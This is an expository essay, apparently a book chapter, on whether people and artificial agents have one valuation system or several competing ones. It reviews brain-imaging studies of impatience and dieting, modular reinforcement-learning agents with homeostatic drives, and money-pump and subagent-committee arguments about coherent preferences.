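In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher asked whether the supposedly impatient brain areas track the value of a reward at every delay. They offered people a choice between $20 immediately and a larger sum later, and worked out each person's discount curve from their choices. Activity in these areas followed the person's curve, falling slowly with delay in patient people and quickly in impatient ones. If the areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen more steeply than the person's valuations did.

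These were largely the areas that McClure's group had assigned to β. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues, 2015) used the locations from both experiments, and three of the four β areas also made up the single system. The two camps therefore disagree more about what the activity measures than about where it is. Kable and Glimcher have the stronger argument. A signal of overall worth would produce the extra activity for money today, whereas it is hard to see why an impatient system would also track the worth of money that is months away.

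Their behavioural results were more surprising. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, gave 10 people between 576 and 720 choices each and found that they fitted neither the standard rational model nor models of inner conflict. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, proposed that people discount from the soonest reward on offer rather than from the present. If D₀ is the delay of that reward, the hyperbola becomes

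V = A / (1 + k(D − D₀)).

In the familiar choice between 50 now and 100 in 1.2 days, someone with a k of 1 values the options at 50 and 45.5, so he chooses the 50. Five days earlier, D₀ is five days and the new formula gives the same values, so he would have chosen the 50 then too, whereas Ainslie's formula predicts that he would have chosen the 100. Someone who fits the new formula is impatient however far off the rewards are and never changes his mind as they approach. This is hard to reconcile with Kirby and Herrnstein's results, in which nearly all participants did switch.

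### Taste and health in dieters' brains

Neither group had shown how self-control might change a value signal. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. For each dieter, the experimenters then picked a food that the dieter had rated neutral on both, and had them choose between it and each of the other foods. One of these choices determined what the dieter ate at the end.

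In their choices, 19 of the dieters showed self-control, refusing most foods that were tasty but unhealthy, while 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controlled group, but only taste in the other group.

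That difference is less informative than it looks, because the experimenters had sorted people by whether health affected their choices. Health was therefore almost bound to affect activity in any area that tracks how much they want a food. The result confirms that the vmPFC represents something like overall worth, but it does not show how health comes to be included. To explain that, Hare and colleagues pointed to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), one of the lateral areas in McClure's second system. In both groups it was more active when people refused a tempting food than when they gave in. Among the self-controlled dieters, those with more activity there had a weaker vmPFC response to tasty, unhealthy food.

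They concluded that the DLPFC adjusts a single value signal. They argued that if it had held a second valuation, its activity would have risen with the health ratings, but it did not. The evidence for the adjustment is indirect, however. They found the DLPFC and the vmPFC coupled only through a neighbouring area, and such correlations do not show which area influences which.

An fMRI study that finds no value signal is also only weak evidence that none exists, because each point in the image averages over many neurons. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2012), in *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations*, recorded from individual neurons in monkeys choosing between rewards with different delays. Neurons in both the DLPFC and the striatum tracked the discounted value of particular targets. But this doesn't show that the DLPFC is a separate valuation system, because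 the monkeys answered by moving their eyes, and the neurons may have been converting the value of a coloured target into a bias towards looking left or right.

### Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex

Magnetic pulses applied through the scalp can temporarily make the brain tissue underneath less active, which lets experimenters test what an area contributes. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) applied them to the left or right lateral prefrontal cortex. A third group received a sham treatment, and participants answered questions such as whether they would prefer $20 today or $30 in two weeks (Live Science, *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*). People chose the immediate money more often after disruption on the left, but not on the right.

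This is much better evidence than a scan would be that the left lateral prefrontal cortex helps people wait, but how it helps is less clear. The pulses made no difference when both sums were delayed, as in a choice between $20 in two weeks and $30 in four. They also did not change how people judged the value of immediate or delayed rewards. The first result is a problem for the "as soon as possible" formula, in which the soonest reward has the same role whether it is due today or in two weeks.

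The second looks a little like akrasia in the laboratory. People still valued the later money as highly as before, yet took the earlier money more often. But they may not have judged that they ought to wait.

### What does an active region show?

Many researchers concluded that the DLPFC inhibits the impulse to take immediate rewards. Kapetaniou and Soutschek (2025), in *Beyond impulse control*, call this a reverse inference, because it starts from an active region and concludes that a particular mental process occurred. The strength of the inference depends on how specific the region is to that process. If an area is active in 80% of tasks that require inhibition and 60% of tasks that do not, and the two kinds of task are equally likely, then seeing the area active raises the probability that a task requires inhibition from 50% to only 57%.

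Researchers have linked the DLPFC not only to inhibition but also to working memory, which keeps information in mind while a person uses it, and to mental effort. Kool and colleagues found a link between effort and self-control in the same areas that McClure and Hare had reported. Among the 50 students they tested, those who more often chose the easier of two tasks also tended to take immediate money over larger sums later (r = −0.49). DLPFC activity may therefore indicate that someone is making a mental effort without showing what that effort consists of.

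Kapetaniou and Soutschek propose that the DLPFC holds distant rewards in working memory and builds up their value, so that an abstract sum next month can compete with a concrete one today. They cite studies in which patience correlated with working memory but had little relation to performance on standard tests of inhibition, such as the Stroop task. People also become more patient when the experimenter ties the later reward to a definite event in their future, which should make the reward easier to imagine but doesn't help them suppress an impulse. McClure and his colleagues had leaned toward the same view in 2004, after noticing that the lateral areas were active even when both rewards were at least a month away and there was little impulse to inhibit.

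Figner's results fit this account only in part. Suppose someone normally values $30 in two weeks at $24 today, $20 in two weeks at $16, and $30 in four weeks at $19.20. If disrupting the DLPFC cuts the value of every delayed reward by a fifth, the $30 in two weeks falls to $19.20, and he takes $20 today instead. The other two fall to $12.80 and $15.36, so he still prefers $30 in four weeks to $20 in two. That explains why only choices with an immediate option changed. But Figner's participants should then also have judged the delayed sums to be worth less, and they did not. Perhaps they could still value a reward when considering it alone, and failed only when they had to keep it in mind while facing a tempting alternative.

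The account is also flexible enough to fit opposite results. When an offer reads "5 euro in 0 days" instead of "5 euro now", people become more patient and their DLPFC is less active. Kapetaniou and Soutschek suggest that the wording makes the later reward seem less abstract by comparison, so the DLPFC is needed less. Reminders of future events also increase patience, but they are associated with stronger DLPFC signals. To predict whether DLPFC activity will rise or fall, researchers would need a separate measure of how abstract each reward seems. Kapetaniou and Soutschek call the account a hypothesis that needs more testing.

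Kapetaniou and Soutschek also review evidence that foreseeing temptation is a different ability from resisting it. Stimulating the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, affected people's willingness to give up access to an immediate reward in advance, but not their ordinary choices between sooner and later rewards. This fits Ainslie's view that people precommit because they expect their preferences to change. Kapetaniou and Soutschek know of no study of what happens in the brain during bundling.

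### Taste before health

Brain scans are too slow to show the order in which taste and health affect a choice that takes a second or two, but hand movements can show it. Sullivan (2015) had people choose between foods by moving a computer mouse, and used the path to estimate when taste and health each began to affect the movement. On average, taste did so about a fifth of a second before health. People whose movements reflected health earlier tended to have better self-control.

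Researchers usually model such choices with the drift-diffusion model, which gives a mathematical form to the running total and threshold that Berkman and colleagues describe. The full model includes random noise, but a simple example can leave it out. Suppose a burger's taste moves the total towards the burger at 2 units a second, a salad's healthiness moves it towards the salad at 3 units a second, and the diner orders when the total is 1 unit from its starting point in either direction. If health starts to count after 0.2 seconds, the total has moved 0.4 units towards the burger by then. It then moves towards the salad at 1 unit a second, and she orders the salad 1.6 seconds after the start. If health would start to count only after 0.6 seconds, she orders the burger at 0.5 seconds, even though health has the same weight in both cases. In 2020 Silvia Maier and colleagues fitted a model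 of this kind to four experiments and found that the time at which an attribute starts to count can change independently of its weight.

A lapse can therefore come from timing alone. But one would also expect a delay of a fifth of a second if a fast system valued taste and a slow one valued health. Choices about money give a little more support to the single comparison. In *Decisions in Motion* (2016), O'Hora, Carey and colleagues had more than 600 visitors to a Dublin exhibition use a mouse to choose between sums of money. When visitors picked the smaller, sooner sum, they did so more quickly and directly the longer the larger one was delayed. Their mouse movements seemed to reflect how close the two options were in value.

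Conclusions about timing depend on the model used, and models can be misleading. In 2026, Ritz and colleagues reanalysed the claim that people lower their threshold on difficult choices and found other explanations, including features of the task and thresholds that fall as time passes. If people become less demanding the longer any choice lasts, difficult choices tend to end at a lower threshold because they take longer. Fitting a model with one fixed threshold for easy choices and another for difficult ones will then give a lower threshold for the difficult choices, as if people had adjusted it on purpose.

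That reanalysis did not concern taste and health, but a similar problem could arise there. If the influence of health grows gradually from the start, fitting a model in which each attribute switches on at a definite moment may give health a falsely late starting time. The mouse paths partly guard against this error because they show the early influence of taste more directly than response times do.

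### One signal, several sources

Kable and Glimcher argue that a few brain areas combine everything into one signal, and they call these areas a "final common pathway" to choice. The phrase comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for the motor neurons on which competing reflexes converge. A leg can't bend and straighten at the same time, so these reflexes have to share the same nerves. A person can likewise take only one of two rewards, so something in the brain must end up favouring one of them. Even if Kable and Glimcher are right, the single signal could still result from competing valuations earlier in the process.

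Several experiments have therefore looked for conflicting valuations at an earlier stage of the decision. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* reports on one by Cendri Hutcherson, Antonio Rangel and two colleagues, in which two prefrontal areas seemed to compete for control of food choices. The researchers speculate that Hare's dieters showed no such competition because the dieters were more used to controlling themselves. In *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021), people chose foods normally, while trying to reduce their desire for the food, or while concentrating on health. Activity in the DLPFC changed with these goals more reliably than activity in the vmPFC, part of which kept responding to taste whatever the goal was. Each area also contributed separately to predicting choices. How well the vmPFC predicted them depended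 on the goal, though this effect was only just significant (p = 0.04).

Two brain areas can each help to predict choices even if both carry the same value, because fMRI is noisy. Two unreliable thermometers in the same room likewise each improve on the other's estimate of the temperature. The areas' separate contributions therefore do not prove that there are separate valuations. Anita Tusche and Cendri Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, asked at which stage a person's goal has its effect. They found the effect in the signals for particular attributes, as one would expect if several inputs feed one valuation.

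The best evidence for two values comes from a game in which accepting a high offer too early can make later offers worse. Economides, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, showed 23 people a series of seven to nine offers worth 3, 5 or 7 tokens, of which they could accept only four to six. At first all three amounts were equally likely, so an offer was worth 5 on average. But if someone accepted a 7 before turning down three offers (unless it was the very first one), 90% of the following offers were worth 3, which lowered the average to 3.3. A 7 was therefore attractive immediately but often bad in the long run, so the experimenters could look for the two values separately.

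They found that activity in the anterior caudate, part of the striatum, tracked the immediate value, while activity in the vmPFC tracked the long-run value. When people resisted a tempting offer, the caudate signal was weaker and the vmPFC signal stronger, and when they gave in, the pattern reversed. This contradicts part of McClure's map, which placed the medial prefrontal cortex in the impatient system. It also counts against the simplest single-signal account. But a player needs to know how many tokens are on offer to judge whether accepting them is wise, so the caudate may supply that number to the vmPFC rather than compete with it.

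Kool and colleagues think that economists can keep two-self models whether two valuations compete, as McClure held, or the DLPFC adjusts a single one, as Hare held. In both cases, a distinct mechanism overrides the preferences that a more basic system would have produced, which is all such a model requires. Kool and colleagues add that Kable and Glimcher never ruled out the kind of adjustment Hare described.

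This is true of the economic model, but it shows how little the model assumes about the brain. If the DLPFC merely keeps a distant reward in mind, it makes people more patient and so qualifies as the long-run self, even though it would have no objective of its own.

### Telling inputs from valuations

A valuation weighs several features of an option against one another, while an input carries information about only one. Researchers could use this difference to tell them apart, but most experiments vary too few features. If only taste and health vary, a brain area that responds to health might be supplying an input, or it might hold a valuation that gives health a lot of weight.

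Suppose a dieter chooses between foods that differ in taste, health and price, and we can infer from her choices that she will pay 20p for an extra point of taste. The first step is to find out whether any brain area outside the final pathway responds to all three features, and how strongly it responds to each relative to the others. An area that responds only to health supplies an input to valuation. If an extra point of taste is worth 10p in one area's response and 60p in another's at the same moment, the two responses are not noisy measurements of the same value, and she probably has two valuations.

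The second step is to disrupt one of these areas and look at the features it should not affect. Soutschek and colleagues (2020), in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, have already combined disruption with scanning by interfering with an area near the back of the brain that helps people imagine the future. According to Kapetaniou and Soutschek, people became less patient, and signals for delayed rewards weakened in both the striatum and the DLPFC. This looks like the loss of an input, but the choices involved only money and delay. Magnetic pulses hardly reach the caudate, so testing the caudate would require animals or patients who already have electrodes in their brains.

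If the disrupted area supplied information about health to a single valuation, the dieter will stop caring about health but still pay 20p for a point of taste. If the area held its own valuation, the price she will pay for taste should also change, to the 60p predicted from scans of the other area.

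## Do learners with several needs do better when divided?

Nobody yet knows whether the brain has one valuation or several, but a programmer can build an artificial animal either way and compare how well each copes. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave a simulated animal four bodily needs. In one version, a single learner judged every move by its effect on the body as a whole. In the other, each need had its own learner, called a module, and the animal made the move with the highest total value across the four. The animal with separate modules learned faster and did better after a sudden change in its body.

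### One reward for the whole body

The undivided version follows a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Every bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, the level that is best for the body. A single number, the drive, measures how far the body is from all its set points:

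D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of a variable, h* is its set point, and n and m determine how much large deviations count. The reward for an action is how much it reduces D.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the values Dulberg and colleagues used, an animal that is 2 units short of food and not thirsty has a drive of √16 = 4. A meal that halves the shortage lowers the drive to 1, so the reward is 3. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the same meal lowers the drive only from √97 to √82, and the reward is about 0.8. Real needs interfere with one another in this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The formula produces this interference with a single valuation that has several inputs, though an observer might take it for a struggle between rival drives.

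Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that collects as much reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ, its total reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal cannot change D₀, its drive at the start, so it does best by keeping its later drives low. If the discount factor γ were 1, only the first and last states would matter, and an animal could go hungry all week as long as it ate at the end. On this theory, an animal needs some discounting to keep its body stable, whereas Ainslie blames steep discounting for people's lapses.

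The theory also allows for self-defeating behaviour. An animal has to estimate what a food will do for it from taste and smell, before digesting it. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth, but not for water that went straight to the stomach. Saccharin tastes as if it will meet a need but doesn't. An animal that keeps seeking it is making an error of measurement, as Socrates would expect.

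### Four needs on a grid

Dulberg's simulated animal moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful at a different corner of a square. At each step it moved to a new location and absorbed whatever was there, while each of its four internal levels fell by 0.004. All four levels started at 0.5, far below their set points of 5. The animal could sense its levels and the resources in a three-by-three patch around it, and it had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

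Both versions used Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates an action value for every possible move. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move available afterwards. The undivided animal had one network, which learned from the fall in total drive. The divided animal had four smaller networks, which all received the same information but each learned from the fall in a single need. Both animals had about 1.09 million adjustable weights, so neither had an advantage in size. The experimenters tested a range of discount factors and used 0.5, which worked best for the undivided animal.

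Learners of this kind usually make some moves at random to explore. The experimenters made every move random at first, then reduced the share of random moves to 1% over a period they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The undivided animal did better with longer periods, but the divided animal did at least as well as the best undivided ones with a period of only one step.

In another test, with a period of 5,000 steps, the divided animals reached steady levels first, while the undivided ones overshot their set points. Halfway through the animals' lives, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, which no animal had experienced before. The divided animals kept their other three levels steady, but the undivided ones lost control of theirs and did not clearly recover.

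Dulberg and colleagues extended the comparison to various environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The divided animals again explored without being told to, adapted well to changing surroundings, and coped better as the number of needs grew. The researchers suggest that this may be why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

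### Why disagreement leads to exploration

Suppose an animal has found food, and its estimates wrongly favour staying nearby. If it has a single learner, it may need a random move to discover the mistake. If its learning is divided among modules, the food module loses influence as the food level approaches its set point, and the other modules begin to control where the animal goes. They may take it to places that the food module rated poorly, and the food module then learns whether those ratings were right. While one module exploits what it has learned, the others are "dragged along" and so explore.

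This is the researchers' hypothesis and may not be the whole explanation. An undivided animal's rewards change as it fills up, so it too has reasons to move on. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an animal with several needs must keep using the water it has found while it looks for food. They suggest that a reward for novelty could help a single learner do this.

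Four networks may also do better than one because they make different mistakes. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work in which combinations of five learning methods, all with the same goal, generally did better than any of the five alone. An experimenter could test whether conflicting needs matter by training all four of Dulberg's networks on the reward for the whole body and checking whether the animal still explored as well.

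### The trouble with adding up plans

Adding up action values has a known flaw. Suppose an animal stands between food and water and can have only one of them, because taking either locks the other away. The food is worth 10 to its food module and the water is worth 8 to its water module. It can also wait, but each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. With Q-learning, the modules arrive at these action values:

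| | Eat | Drink | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water module | 0 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 16.2 |

The food module's value for waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9 because Q-learning calculates it as if the animal will next take the best action *for that module*, which is to eat. The water module's value of 7.2 is likewise calculated as if the animal will drink next. The total includes both values even though the animal cannot eat and drink at once. The animal therefore waits, and since waiting changes nothing, it keeps waiting until it dies.

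Laroche and colleagues give the general form of this example and compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and drink. Unlike the donkey, which has no reason to prefer either, this animal values the food more and still doesn't eat. The flaw gets worse with more needs. With two equally valuable goals, the animal waits if the discount factor is above 1/2, and with four it waits if the factor is above 1/4.

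The remedy comes from Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each module learns by a rule called Sarsa, which uses the action the animal actually takes next instead of the one that would be best for the module. As long as the animal keeps waiting, waiting leads only to more waiting. If each update fully replaces the old value, both modules' values for waiting shrink by a tenth every time. After five updates the total has fallen from 16.2 to 9.6, so the animal eats. If it then faces the same choice repeatedly and occasionally tries waiting, the values settle here:

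| | Eat | Drink | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water module | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The water module now gives waiting a value of 0, because the animal eats afterwards. A single learner rewarded for both food and water would get the same totals, since it would value waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The same holds in general. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be module i's value for action a in situation s. Sarsa moves it towards

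rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′),

where rᵢ is the module's reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the animal does there. Adding this up over all the modules shows that the total, Q(s, a), moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the sum of their rewards. The animal always picks the action with the highest total, so Q(s′, a′) is the highest total available in s′. That makes this the Q-learning rule for a single learner whose reward is r. Laroche and colleagues prove the equivalence for modules that all see the whole situation. If each module sees only part of it, learning may never settle down.

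An animal can therefore have a separate learner for every need and still be a unified maximizer. Each module has its own objective, but it is not a subagent because it doesn't anticipate the other modules or try to block them. This leaves open whether real subagents would become unified through bargaining.

Dulberg's modules learned by ordinary Q-learning, so they had the flaw. It probably did little harm, because the animal couldn't stand still and could meet its other needs after meeting one. The flaw can matter in other tasks. Modules of this kind had learned a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man faster than several undivided networks, but Laroche and colleagues found that they became very unstable with some noise. Modules that learned the value of the policy the agent actually followed scored about as well and tolerated the noise.

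### Did the division make the difference?

Dulberg's two animals differed in their rewards as well as their structure. With exponents of 4 and 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation. A meal that reduces a food shortage from 2 to 1 therefore lowers the drive from 4 to 1 and gives the food module a reward of 3, however thirsty the animal is. The undivided animal also gets 3 for that meal if it isn't thirsty, but only 0.8 if it is 3 units short of water.

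This difference becomes much larger when the experimenters fix the fourth level at 20, which is 15 above its set point, because 15⁴ is 50,625. The undivided animal's reward for the meal is now √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03, while the food module still earns 3. The undivided animal lost control of its other needs just when it was getting almost no reward for meeting them, which may explain much of its collapse. A fairer test would compare the divided animal with a single network that learned from the sum of the four modules' rewards.

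A single learner can also fail when its reward is good. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they earned a homeostatic reward for relieving three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Metoyer then gave them a button that reset all three needs. With the button, only 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

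Yet an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, at least one route to the goal earned more. The best policy was to press the button once or twice and still reach the goal, but the agents failed to learn it. When each press reduced the reward by 0.1, every agent learned the task. If an undivided animal does badly, the cause may therefore be how it learns rather than its use of one reward for everything. Some undivided learners can manage several needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes one that learned to regulate itself with two resources.

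Dividing a controller may also help when its parts have no separate needs or conflicting goals. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller with modules for jobs such as sensing, memory and movement. Over six training runs on a task that involved navigating around a predator, it averaged a score of −2,799, compared with −3,778 and −4,728 for two undivided controllers. The scores varied a lot between runs.

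Dulberg and colleagues expect division to help more in complex environments and with more needs, because a single learner then has many more combinations of circumstances to learn about. But if the single learner does worse because its network is too small, a larger network should close the gap. The experimenters also built the modules in from the start, so their results can't show that a larger learner with several needs would divide itself.

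### Needs as limits

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* points out that eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. This is a good objection to a reward that simply adds amounts of food and water, but it doesn't apply to Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which eating past the set point increases the drive.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept that a single reward can combine many needs, even if the importance of each need changes with circumstances. But because bodily variables have lethal limits, they think a need often sets a limit to stay within rather than a quantity to maximize. For example, an animal might gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of being caught below a set level.

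Suppose an animal must keep its average risk to 1% a day. Foraging in the open brings 10 units of food at a risk of 2%, and foraging under cover brings 3 units at no risk. The animal does best by choosing between them at random each day, with equal probability. No single reward can make it do this. If the reward is the food minus a penalty for each percentage point of risk, a penalty below 3.5 sends the animal into the open every day, and a penalty above 3.5 keeps it under cover every day. At exactly 3.5, it has no preference among mixtures of the two.

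The budget also leads to choices that violate independence, a standard rule of rational choice under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which one is preferred. If the animal has to pick one place to forage permanently, it picks cover, because the risk in the open exceeds its budget. Now suppose bad weather will keep it at home on half of all days, wherever it forages. The open then brings an average of 5 units a day at a risk of 1%, which is within the budget, and cover brings 1.5, so the animal picks the open.

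It is less clear that real animals have budgets like this. An animal might instead treat death as a very large loss. A single reward can represent such a loss, and the weather would then not change the animal's preference. Even an animal with a budget need not contain several agents, since a single learner could follow the same rule. In Dulberg's experiments, which Hamidi and Deacon cite as support for keeping objectives separate, the undivided animal's reward formula may have caused much of its trouble.

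### Weakness of will on a grid

Dulberg and colleagues hope that modular learners will help explain psychological conflict in people, and perhaps replace parts of psychodynamic theory, the tradition that began with Freud. Their simulations show at most that a divided brain could be useful, not that people have one. Their simulated animals also can't be akratic, because the closest thing they have to a judgement of what is best overall is the total of their action values, and they always act on that total except when they move at random.

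Other kinds of arbitration leave more room for akrasia. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2022) models drives as groups of neurons that inhibit each other until one dominates. The simulated rodent stayed mostly near the walls and its home corner and occasionally crossed the open centre, as real rodents do. Suppose one place scores 6 for each of two needs, while another scores 10 for one need and nothing for the other. Adding the scores favours the first place, by 12 to 10, but a contest between drives favours the second. An animal that added the scores but let the strongest drive decide would act against its own overall assessment, which would resemble akrasia if such an assessment counts as a judgement.

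Dulberg's animals also discounted future rewards steeply. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full value, and every module used the same factor. The model in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* also adds up action values, but it allows each module its own discount factor. The total then need not match the values of any single learner, and preferences can reverse.

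Heinzelmann's diner, who discounts dessert by 50% an hour and sleep by 10%, could have one module for dessert and another for sleep. Dessert is worth 10, and sleep, which starts four hours after dessert, is worth 8. Three hours before dessert, she prefers sleep because its discounted value is 3.8 and dessert's is 1.25, but at the table she prefers dessert, by 10 to 5.2.

Suppose she must choose at that earlier time between going to the restaurant and going home. With Q-learning, the restaurant is worth 1.25 to the dessert module and 3.8 to the sleep module, because each module's value is calculated as if that module will control what she orders. The total is 5.1, compared with 3.8 for going home, so she goes to the restaurant and eats the dessert. With Russell and Zimdars's remedy, the restaurant is worth 0 to the sleep module, because she will in fact order dessert there, so she goes home.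 But if a friend takes her to the restaurant, she still orders the dessert.

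## Would conflicting parts merge into one maximizer?

The modules in a simulated animal can act together as a single maximizer without bargaining, if each one learns from what the animal actually does. Subagents would be harder to unify, because each would pursue its own objective against the others. Some decision theorists and AI safety researchers nevertheless expect subagents to reach a single ranking of outcomes by bargaining. Their argument starts from the observation that inconsistent preferences lead to losses.

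### Paying for what one already had

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a new professor in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in prestige. He starts as a full professor. The dean charges him $20 to become an assistant professor, $20 to move from there to associate, and another $20 to become a full professor again, which leaves him in his original job with $60 less.

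Philosophers call this a money pump. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) write in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that its victims "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free".

A professor who knows about all three offers can avoid exploitation by stopping after the first exchange. He realises that he would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would bring him back to the full professorship with less money, and he prefers the assistant's post to that. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first offers to end the conversation for $20 and leave the professor where he is. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him the associate's post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant's. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that he would choose assistant over full at the last offer, so he would choose associate over assistant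 at the second. Refusing the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 to stay a full one, even though he could have stayed one for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Someone with Ainslie's discount curve can lose money in a similar way. Suppose he has a claim to 50 due in five days, and a dealer offers to exchange it for a claim to 100 due 1.2 days later than that. With a k of 1, he would pay up to 5.6 now for this exchange, and when the 50 falls due, he would pay up to 4.5 to reverse it. If each exchange costs 1, he ends up with his original 50 and is 2 poorer. If he sees this coming, he will refuse to pay for the first exchange unless he can make it irreversible.

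Many AI safety researchers have concluded from such examples that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximized one utility function, since otherwise it would keep wasting resources. But an agent can lack a utility function without having circular preferences.

### A committee that nobody can pump

John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Both will accept a change from plain cheese to either topping, or from one topping to both. But they won't switch from one topping to the other, because the member who would lose their preferred topping objects.

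Nobody can use this committee as a money pump. Every exchange it makes leaves at least one member better off and neither worse off, so no series of exchanges can bring it back to where it started.

The committee's preferences are incomplete: for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains the difference between indifference and a gap in preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose whichever pot has an extra dollar added. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, taking £1 off the mushroom pizza does not make the pepperoni lover prefer it. A utility function would have to give mushroom the same number as pepperoni both with and without the discount,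 but the committee prefers discounted mushroom to full-price mushroom.

The committee's choice also depends on its history. If it starts with cheese, it will accept whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it is offered first, then refuse the other. Wentworth's other example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. His preferences become consistent if we treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as different outcomes. But he can never choose between those two, because he cannot change where he came from, so his preferences don't rank them against each other. Similarly, each trader in a financial market may maximize a utility function, but the market as a whole has none, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

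According to Wentworth, a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options as long as they contain no cycles. He sees this as theoretical support for the idea that people have negotiating subagents, and he would bet that a complete map of a brain would show several optimizers rather than one.

The support is weaker than it looks, because if a committee can represent any such preferences, it can also represent those of one indecisive person, such as Joanna with her husband's cousin. One reader of the essay also thought that unanimity sounded more like a unified mind, and that people with a lot of akrasia instead struggle internally over who is in control.

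### How a contract could fill the gaps

Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with the argument that the members of such a committee can gain by signing a contract before any offers arrive. In their example, they are choosing a pizza together and have these utilities:

| | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
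|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose they get only one offer. Half the time they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With their vetoes they always keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they both give up these vetoes in advance, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2. The contract also completes their preferences, since they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

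This contract does not work if the offers are lopsided. Suppose they start with mushroom only 20% of the time. Without a contract, David averages 2.6 and John 1.2. David would refuse to sign because the contract would lower his average to 2.2, since he would usually give up anchovy for pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem with a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his only with a probability of 1/4, and they make the draw as soon as they sign. They end up with anchovy 80% of the time, as they would have without a contract, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. David averages 2.8 and John 1.4, so both gain.

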